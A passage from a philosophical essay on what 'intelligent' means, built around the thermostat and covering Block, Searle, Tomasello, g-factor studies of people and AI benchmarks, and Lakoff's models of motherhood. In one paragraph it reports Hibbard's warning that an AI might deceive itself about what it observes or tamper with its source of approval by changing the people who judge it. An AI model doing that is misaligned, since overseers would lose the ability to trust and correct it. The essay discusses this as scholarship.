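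Coelho Mollo avoids Block's argument differently, by offering his four marks of intelligent behaviour as a working description rather than a definition. Similarly, a doctor can use fever to detect infections without believing that fever is infection, and fever is still a useful sign even if a rare patient has one without an infection. Coelho Mollo accepts that his description also misses people with locked-in syndrome, who are intelligent but can't show it.

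Block had considered a version of this reply. He said it would carry some weight if anyone gave a reason to think a behavioural conception would help science, but nobody had. Coelho Mollo gives such a reason, which is that researchers who study people, other animals and machines can share a behavioural notion. So Coelho Mollo can be right about how to find intelligence, and Block about what it is. But this won't satisfy Viktor, who wants to know what the symptoms indicate.

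### A new meaning for an old word

Block also considers whether adding a condition about the inside simply gives "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, copies the second's reply against the first, and continues this way. He is sure to either draw both games or win one and lose the other. People who took him for a genius will change their minds when they learn that he was using a method from a comic book. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead.

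The story makes a good case that people sometimes care about what happens inside something when they call it intelligent, but it doesn't show that they always do. Block also says that by "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another. Nora could accept his whole argument, agree that the thermostat has no thought or reason, and still call it slightly intelligent in her own sense.

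Some critics of Block attribute the machine's lack of intelligence to its conversation instead. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, which would mean that it is no counterexample to behavioural definitions. One obvious weakness is that the machine can't discuss today's news, because the programmers finished their list before it happened. Block replies that ignorance of the news is not stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

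### The Chinese room and the thermostat's beliefs

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, focuses more on what inner states mean to the system that has them. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for choosing which symbols to send out based only on the shapes of the symbols that come in. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. By following the rules he is running a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

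Searle's argument rules out far more than Block's. The lookup-table machine fails because it does so little, but Searle says he would understand no Chinese whatever program he followed, even one that imitated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could carry out that program by opening and closing valves on a huge system of water pipes, and Searle says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Block thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that the others fail because their states don't affect one another the way our mental states do.

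The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Barack and Jaegle similarly credit the thermostat, furnace and house together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so Searle thinks the system couldn't understand it either.

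That last step is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person may do something that the person can't. For example, people can't say how they keep their bodies near 37°C, yet a part of each person's brain does this. Regulating temperature isn't understanding, so the example doesn't show that the memorised program understands anything, but Searle needs a further reason to say that it doesn't. His view still has defenders. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published soon after his death, uses the Chinese room to distinguish what current AI does from human thought.

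Searle quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and asked what it would take for that "hunk of metal" on the wall to have real ones. In his view, a real belief has content, is supposed to match the world, and is true if certain conditions are met. It can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. Searle said that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is wrong. He argued that such a theory would imply that minds are everywhere, and AI researchers could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

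A thermostat partly meets this description, since people naturally call it mistaken when heat from a lamp gives it a false temperature reading. But nothing in the device corresponds to a nervous or superstitious belief.

McCarthy's comparison with numbers suggests an answer to the objection that minds would be everywhere. We can count one as a number and still distinguish it from seven, and we can likewise attribute three beliefs to a thermostat and still distinguish it from a person. McCarthy also did not attribute beliefs to everything. His remark covered most machines that can solve problems, whereas Searle's list of things that would absurdly have beliefs included a telephone and a light switch.

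Searle can answer that a thermostat differs from a person in kind, not just in degree. In his view, we say that a door "knows" when to open because tools extend our own purposes, and the adding machine in his example understands nothing at all. McCarthy's theory doesn't identify a point at which understanding begins, so it can't rule out Searle's view. But Searle said that he was asserting his starting point about thermostats without arguing for it, and someone who shares McCarthy's view has no reason to accept it.

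### Whether meaning depends on an observer

In 2014 Searle drew the line between minds and machines in another way, in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his review of Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He distinguished *observer-independent* features, which exist whatever anyone thinks, from *observer-relative* ones, which a thing has only because people use or interpret it in a certain way. Woodruff's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises one example, in which a computer adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it. By this standard, people have observer-independent intelligence, while machines have only the observer-relative kind.

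In an exchange of letters with Floridi, also in The New York Review of Books, Searle listed temperature gauges among the things that contain information only relative to an observer. McGinn (2014), writing in support of Searle, called this kind of information "projected", as opposed to "intrinsic".

Floridi agreed that digital systems can't think or know, but he objected that the two categories leave out properties that depend on a relation between things. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it. That doesn't make it a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. He thought forcing information into one category or the other was as naive as insisting that a border between two countries must lie inside one of them.

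His point applies well to a thermostat. The strip bends with the room's temperature and lights the furnace whether or not anyone looks at it, while a gauge on the wall does nothing until somebody reads it. Searle would say that the strip only causes the heating and doesn't mean anything. That is plausible, but what the strip does in the house still doesn't depend on an observer.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, accepts part of Searle's view but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong name for it. A heart pumps blood whoever is watching, and a chair that nobody ever sits on is still a chair. In his view, a device is a computer because somebody once assigned 0 and 1 to two of its electrical states, such as a low and a high voltage, and they could have assigned them the other way round. Preston compares this to money, because there is a fact about whether a piece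 of paper is currency, but only because someone with the authority made it so.

On Preston's account, a digital thermostat computes only because people assign 0s and 1s to its physical states. The old metal-strip thermostat needs no such assignment. Somebody chose the numbers on its dial, but its contact closes at a certain temperature however anyone interprets it. The simpler device therefore depends less on interpretation than the cleverer one, so freedom from interpretation can't be what makes a system intelligent.

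### Experience, motives and danger

Searle's test is ultimately whether a system has conscious experience. He told Floridi that all information depends on conscious minds, and he held that a machine without consciousness can't have real motives either. The test is easy to apply to a thermostat only because hardly anyone thinks a thermostat feels the cold. It is also stricter than Block's, since thought or reason might exist without feeling. The philosopher David Chalmers takes the opposite view from Searle about programs. A reply to Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, quotes him as holding that a system which duplicated both our behaviour and our internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind.

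Bostrom's book warns that a machine far more intelligent than people could threaten them. Searle replied that computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves. He agreed that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that it does not matter whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. But he argued that people who fear a malicious machine fear real malice, which requires consciousness.

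Even if machines have no consciousness, and therefore no malice, they could still be dangerous. The thermostat that somebody wired to an air conditioner by mistake has no motives, but on a January night it could freeze the pipes and kill a sick person asleep in the house. Searle's chess example also counts against his argument. If a program can beat people at chess without really wanting to win, a more capable one might beat them at other things without really wanting to.

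Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. Without any malice, a machine might deceive itself about what it observes, as a thermostat would if it could heat its own strip and leave the house cold. It might also tamper with the source of its approval, for instance by changing the people who judge it. Hibbard expects that people who use such machines to compete with one another will be careless about these risks.

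Hibbard is less fair to Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes producing it are wrong. Searle was writing about building an artificial brain that does what real brains do, and the inner processes obviously matter for that project.

Searle's conclusion is easier to defend if it is read more narrowly. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as dismissing only the idea of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, adds that on Searle's view people can still misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. But if Searle was only denying that machines have intentions, he hadn't answered a warning about what they might do. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from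 an AI safety institute, says his review exposes real ambiguities in our concepts of mind but barely addresses Bostrom's ideas. Some of the remaining dangers also come from mistakes rather than misuse, such as wiring the thermostat to the air conditioner.

### Whose goals they are

Both people and machines can have goals they didn't choose. The psychologist Michael Tomasello describes living things in terms that almost fit a thermostat. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) says that some organisms evolved as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether their actions are working. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that humans' animal ancestors had a series of increasingly complex architectures of this kind, and that AI researchers could learn from them.

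According to You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, Tomasello counts a thermostat as a simple goal-directed agent because it acts to close the gap between the actual temperature and its target, whereas current AI systems only respond to stimuli. The same website's entry on *Michael Tomasello* groups thermostats with language models as machines, so the website is an unreliable guide to his opinion. The first version fits better with his writing on organisms as feedback systems. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* adds that the contrast applies to current systems and need not be permanent. An AI agent that acts, checks the result and tries again already has this sort of feedback loop.

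If the first version is right, a thermostat has something that a far more capable language model lacks, because Tomasello's criterion concerns how a system's parts are organised rather than how capable it is. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise uses "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes agency possible.

A feedback loop may be enough for a system to have a goal, but it doesn't make the goal the system's own. The householder chose the thermostat's target of 20 degrees. But an outside origin doesn't by itself show that a goal isn't the system's own, because evolution gave people hunger and the fear of heights without their choosing either.

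Suppose a nursery has a thousand greenhouses, each with a thermostat set at random. Every year the owner throws out the thermostats from greenhouses where the seedlings died and replaces them with copies of the others, with the dials turned slightly up or down. After twenty years nearly all of them are set close to 23 degrees, though nobody picked that number. Training an AI system is similar in that developers decide what to reward, but nobody writes the settings that training produces. Yet selection hasn't made the goal the thermostat's own, because each thermostat is still the same kind of device and benefits no more from 23 degrees than from 10.

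An amoeba differs from these thermostats because it dies if it doesn't find food. Perhaps a goal is a system's own when the system is harmed by failing to reach it. By that test, a thermostat built to shatter in a frost would have its own goal of keeping the house warm, but it wouldn't be any more intelligent. So whether a system has its own goals seems to be a separate question from whether it is intelligent.

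Block, Searle and Coelho Mollo all deny that a system's origin determines whether it is intelligent. Block says his lookup-table machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it. Searle accepts that an artificial machine with nerve cells enough like ours could think, since the same causes would have the same effects. Coelho Mollo wants a notion of intelligence that doesn't favour natural selection over design.

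Training might matter more to whether a system's inner states mean anything to it. On one account of cognition that Coelho Mollo discusses, that meaning has to come from the system's own history and workings. Training is part of that history in a way that a stranger turning the system's dial is not. But this wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thinks no program is enough for meaning, however it came about.

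### Structure that is useful

A recent proposal tries to say exactly what kind of inner organisation counts. Crystals, flames and hurricanes all maintain order, and some such systems even carry information about their surroundings, but nobody calls them intelligent. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that they lack internal structure that helps them predict and control what matters to them. He measures it like this:

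C = I(M; Z | H)

- M is the system's present internal state.
- Z is whatever part of the future environment matters to its survival or its goal.
- H is the record of what the system has sensed and done so far in the current episode.
- I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing M tells an observer about Z beyond what H already tells.

A thermostat would score zero. Once the record of past temperatures includes a moment when the room was at 19 or 20 degrees, it determines whether the switch is open or closed, so looking at the switch as well doesn't help predict the future. A device that had learned from earlier days what time the household gets up would score more than zero, because it would contain information that today's record doesn't.

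Djordjevic illustrates the measure with three simple agents that each see two random bits. The first bit determines which action keeps the agent safe, and the second is irrelevant. One learns the rule, another memorises every combination of the two bits, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. He also estimates each agent's *adaptive reach*, its success across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

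| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The measure distinguishes the third agent, which stores as much as the first but nothing useful. It doesn't separate the rule learner from the lookup table, the distinction Block cared about, because both have one useful bit. The lookup table wastes memory and uses 50% more energy in training, but the two differ most clearly in adaptive reach, which is a measure of achievement. Djordjevic accepts this, and wants people to report useful structure, reach and efficiency separately rather than as one number. He expects a purely reactive controller to do well in its own niche and have little reach beyond it, which fairly describes a thermostat.

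His measure also doesn't settle whom the structure must be useful to. For living things he suggests survival as the goal, but for artificial systems he allows goals that someone else specifies. A thermostat that learned the household's habits would therefore get credit for being useful to the household, but Viktor could still object that the goal isn't the thermostat's own.

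## How several properties came to share one word

People learn the word "intelligent" mostly by hearing others use it about people, and in people the properties that Nora and Viktor care about usually occur together. Someone who gets good results at work can generally also learn new tasks, explain what they are doing and pursue goals of their own. A child learning the word could take it to mean any one of these properties and would still apply it to almost the same people among their parents, teachers and friends.

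Suppose Nora grew up using "intelligent" for anything that gets good results by responding to its situation, and Viktor for anything that understands its situation. They could agree about everyone they met for years without noticing the difference. But they would disagree about a thermostat, which gets good results but understands little or nothing. Neither would be misusing the word by the standards of the people they learned it from, who may never have had to choose between the two meanings.

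In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander calls ordinary concepts "bundles of useful correlations". When he says that Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. The word "strength" covers all these abilities because they nearly always go together. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, Alexander says, people could reasonably give up the word.

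A steel beam poses the same problem for "strong" as a thermostat does for "intelligent". People who can lift a heavy sack can also hold one up, so speakers never needed separate words for the two abilities. A beam can hold up a house but can't lift anything. Nobody argues about whether beams are really strong, probably because little depends on the answer.

The word "intelligent" was hard to apply to animals long before machines raised the same problem. Descartes thought animals were automata that felt no pain, while Locke, Hume and Rousseau thought they were much more like people (Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura, *Who Owns Intelligence?*, 2024).

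So two people who both learned the word properly can still disagree. But one of them could be wrong, because the word might have stood for just one of the properties all along.

### Eight systems and six properties

The table below compares eight systems. *Task success* means doing at least one job well, and *generality* means doing many different ones. *Learning* means improving with practice. A system has its *own goals* if nobody else set them, *understanding* if its inner states mean something to it, and *experience* if it feels anything. "Contested" means that informed people disagree.

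| System | Task success | Generality | Learning | Own goals | Understanding | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | Contested | No |
| Learning thermostat | Yes | No | A little | No | Contested | No |
| Lookup-table machine | Yes | Contested | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | No | Some do | No | Contested | No |
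| Octopus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Probably |
| Infant | Little | Little | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| Current AI agent | Yes | Yes, unevenly | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |

An ordinary adult would get "yes" in every column and a stone would get "no", so speakers who only had to tell people from stones would never need to know which column they meant. The choice of column matters a great deal for other systems, such as an infant, which learns all day but can do very little, and the lookup-table machine, which talks far better than an infant but will never learn anything.

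The thermostat's understanding is contested because McCarthy credited it with beliefs and Searle denied that it had any. People may disagree about whether the lookup-table machine is general, because it can talk about anything but can only talk. Whether infants understand depends largely on what counts as understanding. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), one school of psychologists holds that basic cognitive systems appear in infants before language does, and that other animals have them too.

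An octopus's abilities are hard to compare with ours. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, reports that octopuses can find their way through simple mazes and unscrew jars to get food, but learn these tasks rather slowly. Yet some captive octopuses work out within minutes that they can put out a bright light by squirting water at it. Hoffmann suspects that they learn the laboratory tasks slowly because they aren't motivated. Octopuses also carry coconut shell halves around and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. They probably have conscious experience, since a group of neuroscientists declared in 2012 that octopuses, like mammals and birds, have the neural basis for consciousness.

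### How mental abilities go together in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who said they had found no general factor. Test scores correlated positively in all of them, and a general factor accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, sometimes more.

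This component is the *general factor*, or *g*. For example, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* calculates it from the scores of about 27,000 people who took up to four tests. The correlations between pairs of tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The researchers assumed that each score reflects one shared factor plus something specific to that test. They estimated each test's *loading*, which is its correlation with the shared factor. The loadings were 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79, ignoring a minus sign on a test where a low score is better. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for, and the four squares average 0.40.

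Another common method, principal component analysis, gives 55% for the same four tests because it also counts some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist writing in Cato Unbound (2007), compares *g* to longitude. He says that researchers defined *g* rather than discovering it, just as nobody discovered the Greenwich meridian, because any set of related tests must have a largest dimension. Deary and colleagues reject the similar claim that the statistical method guarantees a general factor. Four unrelated tests would still have a largest component, but it would account for only about a quarter of the differences in scores. Turkheimer is right that some dimension has to be the largest, but its size depends on the people and the tests.

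The pattern is widespread but not uniform. *Illusory Essences* notes that researchers have found it in 31 non-Western nations, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports something like it in birds. However, *g versus c* notes that sets of test items often include low, zero or even negative correlations, and suggests dropping those items from later versions of a test, which would make abilities look more closely related than they are. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations weakened, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, so the strength of the pattern can change within a generation.

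Nobody knows what causes *g*. Serpico observes in *What Kind of Kind is Intelligence?* that the letter stands both for a statistical result and for an ability that is supposed to explain test scores. The statistical result is well established, but the ability might not exist. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how tests could correlate without such an ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A general factor will appear even though no single process causes it.

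Genetic evidence gives some support to a single underlying cause. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* found that the genetic influences on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.45. After the researchers removed the genetic part of *g*, the average fell to −0.07, so one shared factor accounts for most of the overlap. But removing what the tests share is bound to bring the average close to zero, and genes that affect many of Thomson's small processes could produce the same overlap.

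All of this evidence is about performance. Everyone who took these tests presumably had experiences and goals, so the scores can't show whether either goes together with ability. In the table, *g* connects different kinds of task success, but it isn't evidence about the last three columns.

### Whether they go together in machines

Researchers have done similar analyses of AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) studied 591 models and found that those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found the same pattern.

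| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, some the same model at different settings | 12 | Principal component | 79% |

Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people, so abilities seem to correlate even more strongly in AI models. But they suspect their benchmarks were too similar, which would inflate the result. They decline to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because that would require success on spatial as well as verbal tests.

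The figures are also high because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, children with bigger feet spell better, but only because they are older. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment to results from July 2026, the general factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no fall at all. Neither adjustment is entirely fair to the one-property view, since newer models may be better at everything because they have more of some general ability.

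Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has begun to split. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The later group contained four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm anything. The best models were also near full marks on some benchmarks, which can weaken correlations by itself. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

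A single factor doesn't account for all the variation in scores, though. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. The paper also found that as models grew, their scores could improve on one benchmark and worsen on another. In Zhu's data, a model's average score on other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation on tests of professional and multi-step work, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%.

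Krakauer looked for unevenness by subtracting the general component, a model's overall level, from its five test scores and examining the remainders. Models that did better than expected on school arithmetic problems tended to do worse than expected on PhD-level science questions, with a correlation of −0.80. Part of this apparent specialisation is an effect of the method. A model's five remainders must roughly cancel out, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between pairs of tests. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so it is no evidence that models are specialising, though the particular contrast between arithmetic and science may be real.

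### Learning and doing

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, but people also call someone intelligent for being quick to learn. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, published in AI Prospects, Eric Drexler observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Skill and the ability to learn normally go together, since adults get their skills by learning. But an expert with anterograde amnesia may still be highly skilled despite being unable to form new memories and learn.

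AI developers routinely separate task success from learning. They train a model, test it and then release it, and the released version can do a great deal of work without further training. Drexler argues that people assume an advanced AI system must keep modifying itself as it works because they are used to thinking of machines as people. He also argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems and need not belong to a being with a will, which separates task success from having goals too.

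Learning and doing aren't completely separate. An AI agent can use what it read earlier in a task, and it can keep notes for later tasks, even if its underlying model doesn't change. Some people would call this learning and others looking things up, so that cell of the table is contested.

Drexler's distinction also affects how we should interpret the general factor in AI models. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac interpreted the factor they found as general *achievement*, which resembles a person's accumulated knowledge more than the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. They studied models from 2023 or earlier, so their conclusion may not apply to current ones. But it shows that a factor can cover a wide range of tasks and still be a poor guide to how well a system would learn a new one.

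### The case against a single scale

The philosopher Susan Schneider has criticised the idea that AI progresses linearly from narrow to human-level to superhuman intelligence. She calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops her criticism and contrasts the "strange intelligence" of AI with the "familiar" intelligence of beings that think like us.

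Their main argument is that a system's score on any single scale depends on how tasks are weighted. Building such a scale would require listing all the kinds of task, deciding how much each should count and combining the results. One reasonable method might give a system a score of 3.56, and another equally reasonable method a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

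Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people also fall for optical illusions. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities, because the link between IQ scores and other abilities was found in humans. They mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as current weaknesses of AI. These gaps may close quickly, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give each ability.

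How serious the problem is depends on which systems are being compared. If one model beats another at everything, it will come out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Strong correlations between benchmarks bring many comparisons close to this case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses a lot of information only if the correlations are weak, but they assume too quickly that the correlations are weak. Correlations among people's mental tests are moderate, and those among AI benchmarks are high. Their argument is much stronger for very different systems, such as an octopus and a language model, which have no set of tests in common.

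They give "intelligence" one meaning, the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that this capacity has far too many dimensions to be ranked on a single scale.

### The comparison with gold

The one-property view explains well why people disagree about unusual cases. Before modern chemistry, people recognised gold by its colour, weight, softness and resistance to tarnish. These tests usually gave the same result, but iron pyrite is yellow and isn't gold. Chemists later found that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, which explains why its other properties go together. They didn't conclude that "gold" had one meaning for yellow things and another for heavy things. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words like "gold" had always referred to the underlying substance, even when nobody knew what it was.

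Intelligence might be similar, with solving problems, learning quickly and understanding all being rough signs of one underlying capacity. Nora and Viktor would be like two prospectors, one judging gold by colour and the other by weight. They might disagree about a piece of pyrite, but a chemist could tell them who was right. This *hidden-nature objection* attacks step 2 of the argument for pluralism about the word, because it implies that one of the properties is the only correct meaning.

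Oldenburg and colleagues divide realism into three claims: a single computational process makes systems intelligent, science can discover it, and researchers can rank systems by how nearly they achieve it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests what such a process might be. He describes animal intelligence as a large neural network arranged to learn efficiently, and thinks that bigger, better-arranged networks with more training do better at a wide range of tasks. This would explain why chimpanzees outdo cows, and why GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at mathematics and writing. He compares the 0.72 correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands.

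If something like this is the hidden nature of intelligence, the thermostat is not intelligent, because its metal strip has no network that learns. The lookup-table machine has no such network either. However well they performed, both would only resemble intelligent things, as fool's gold resembles gold.

But a word doesn't always turn out to refer to a single substance. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people still call both of them jade. To show that intelligence is more like gold than jade, researchers would have to find a mechanism that people, octopuses and AI systems share and that explains their abilities. The general factors don't yet provide one, because *g* describes differences among people while the factor from benchmarks describes differences among AI models, and the two could have completely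 different causes. Alexander defends intelligence only as a useful bundle and doesn't claim to have found a hidden essence.

The octopus makes this search harder, because most of its nerve cells are in its arms. Oldenburg and colleagues say that a pluralist would take this as evidence that intelligence belongs to a particular body in a particular environment. A realist can reply that one process may be spread over several places. That reply is fair, but it shows only that the octopus is compatible with realism, not that an octopus and a person run the same process.

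People also fix what the words refer to in different ways. Prospectors could point to coins and nuggets that everyone accepted as gold, and chemists could ask what those samples were made of. The samples that everyone accepts as intelligent are people, who succeed at tasks, learn, understand and have experiences. Pointing at people therefore doesn't determine which of these properties "intelligent" stands for. If chemists had only ever had samples of gold that were also magnetic, they would have had to decide whether a metal needed to be magnetic to count as gold.

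Suppose researchers found the mechanism behind *g*, and found the same one in AI models. They could then explain why so many abilities go together. But a system might have this mechanism and feel nothing, or use it only for goals that somebody else chose. Likewise, someone could know why strong arms go with strong legs without knowing whether a steel beam is strong. So a person can accept a general factor, even one with a known cause, and still want separate words for general ability, experience and having one's own goals. Someone who holds the one-property view could reserve the word "intelligence" for the mechanism. That might be sensible, but Viktor wouldn't have to agree just because researchers had found the mechanism.

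### Whether pluralism makes the word empty

Oldenburg and colleagues also identify a problem for pluralism. If intelligence means any cognitive strategy that helps a creature cope with its environment, then every surviving species is intelligent in its own way, and calling an animal intelligent would tell us almost nothing about it. They conclude that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous to others, efficient or innovative a system is.

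Their principle that a concept explains nothing if it applies to everything is too strong. Mass applies to every ordinary object and still explains a great deal, because objects have different amounts of it. But pluralists about capacities can't defend "intelligence" this way, since they deny that different systems have more or less of one thing. If every creature is intelligent and none is more intelligent than another, calling a creature intelligent explains nothing.

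One could narrow the concept of intelligence to what an individual learns or works out for itself, though this would exclude many successful adaptations. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, say that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for its homing instinct, even though pigeons can return from more than 100 kilometres away. We treat homing as a normal skill for the species, like walking in humans. But the narrower concept would still apply a single standard to all species, and the pluralists that Oldenburg and colleagues describe say no such standard is possible.

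Gardner and colleagues similarly worry that recent writers have stretched the concept of intelligence "perhaps to the breaking point", and mention one who applies it to the Earth and to planetary systems. They propose a list of "symptoms of intelligence" for judging new candidates, which again requires a common standard.

Pluralism about the word largely avoids the problem because it doesn't broaden any property. Ordinary thermostats don't learn, chess programs aren't general and stones have no goals. Every column of the table has at least one clear "no", so each property still distinguishes some systems from others. Oldenburg and colleagues' remedy is to ask about more specific properties, which is close to *concept-splitting*, or replacing one disputed word with several.

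Pluralists about the word "intelligent" have to specify which sense they mean. Almost anything is intelligent in some sense, so saying this of a thermostat tells us very little. They also have to limit which properties count as intelligence. Otherwise, someone could call a stone intelligent by counting staying put as one of those properties. Howard Gardner applies a limit of this kind to human intelligences. He originally proposed seven and often gets letters suggesting new ones, such as humour or cooking, but he accepts a candidate only if it meets eight criteria, and in forty years he has added one.

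## What the question "Who is the real mother?" shows

### Five models of motherhood

"Intelligent" isn't the only word that covers several properties. "Mother" does too, and people have had much more practice with the cases in which those properties come apart. The linguist George Lakoff (1987), in *Women, fire and dangerous things*, argued that English speakers combine five models of what a mother is:

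- *Birth*: she gives birth to the child.
- *Genetic*: she supplies the child's genetic material.
- *Nurturance*: she brings the child up.
- *Marital*: she is married to the child's father.
- *Genealogical*: she is a particular female ancestor, the nearest one on the family tree.

In most families one woman fits all five. A stepmother may fit only the marital model, and an egg donor only the genetic one.

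*Categorisation and idealised cognitive models* (Evans and Green, 2006) reproduces five sentences that Lakoff invented, in which "real mother" picks out different women. In the first, an adopted person doesn't know who their real mother is, meaning the woman who gave birth to them. In the second, a woman who isn't nurturing doubts that she could ever be a real mother to her child. The third speaker was an embryo when their real mother died, and another woman later carried and gave birth to them. The fourth speaker's genetic mother supplied the egg, and their real mother gave birth to them and raised them. The fifth speaker has genes from the eggs of twenty women but calls none of those women their real mother, using the term only for the woman who gave birth to them.

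The third and fourth speakers describe the same biological arrangement, in which one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, but each calls a different woman the real mother. Both sentences are ordinary English. However, the examples use only three of the five models, and some are less clear than their labels suggest. The adopted person's birth mother was almost certainly also their genetic mother, so that sentence doesn't show which model the speaker had in mind.

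Lakoff also observed that when the models diverge, people still feel a "strong pull" to treat one as the most important. Dictionary writers apparently feel it too, but they favor different models. Evans and Green report that many dictionaries put birth first, while Lakoff found one that gave priority to nurturance and another to the genealogical model.

The usual case also affects how people understand more specific terms. *Describing gender categories*, a blog post on Lakoff's theory, quotes his example of an unmarried woman who gives up her baby for adoption and then gets a job. She is a mother who works, but she isn't a "working mother", because that phrase suggests someone raising a child. Lakoff thought that people understand "birth mother" and "foster mother" in the same way, by comparison with a woman who fills every part of the role. So replacing a word with several narrower ones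 doesn't always remove its old associations. Someone who replaces "intelligent" with "learns" and "has goals" may still picture a person.

### Objections to Lakoff's evidence

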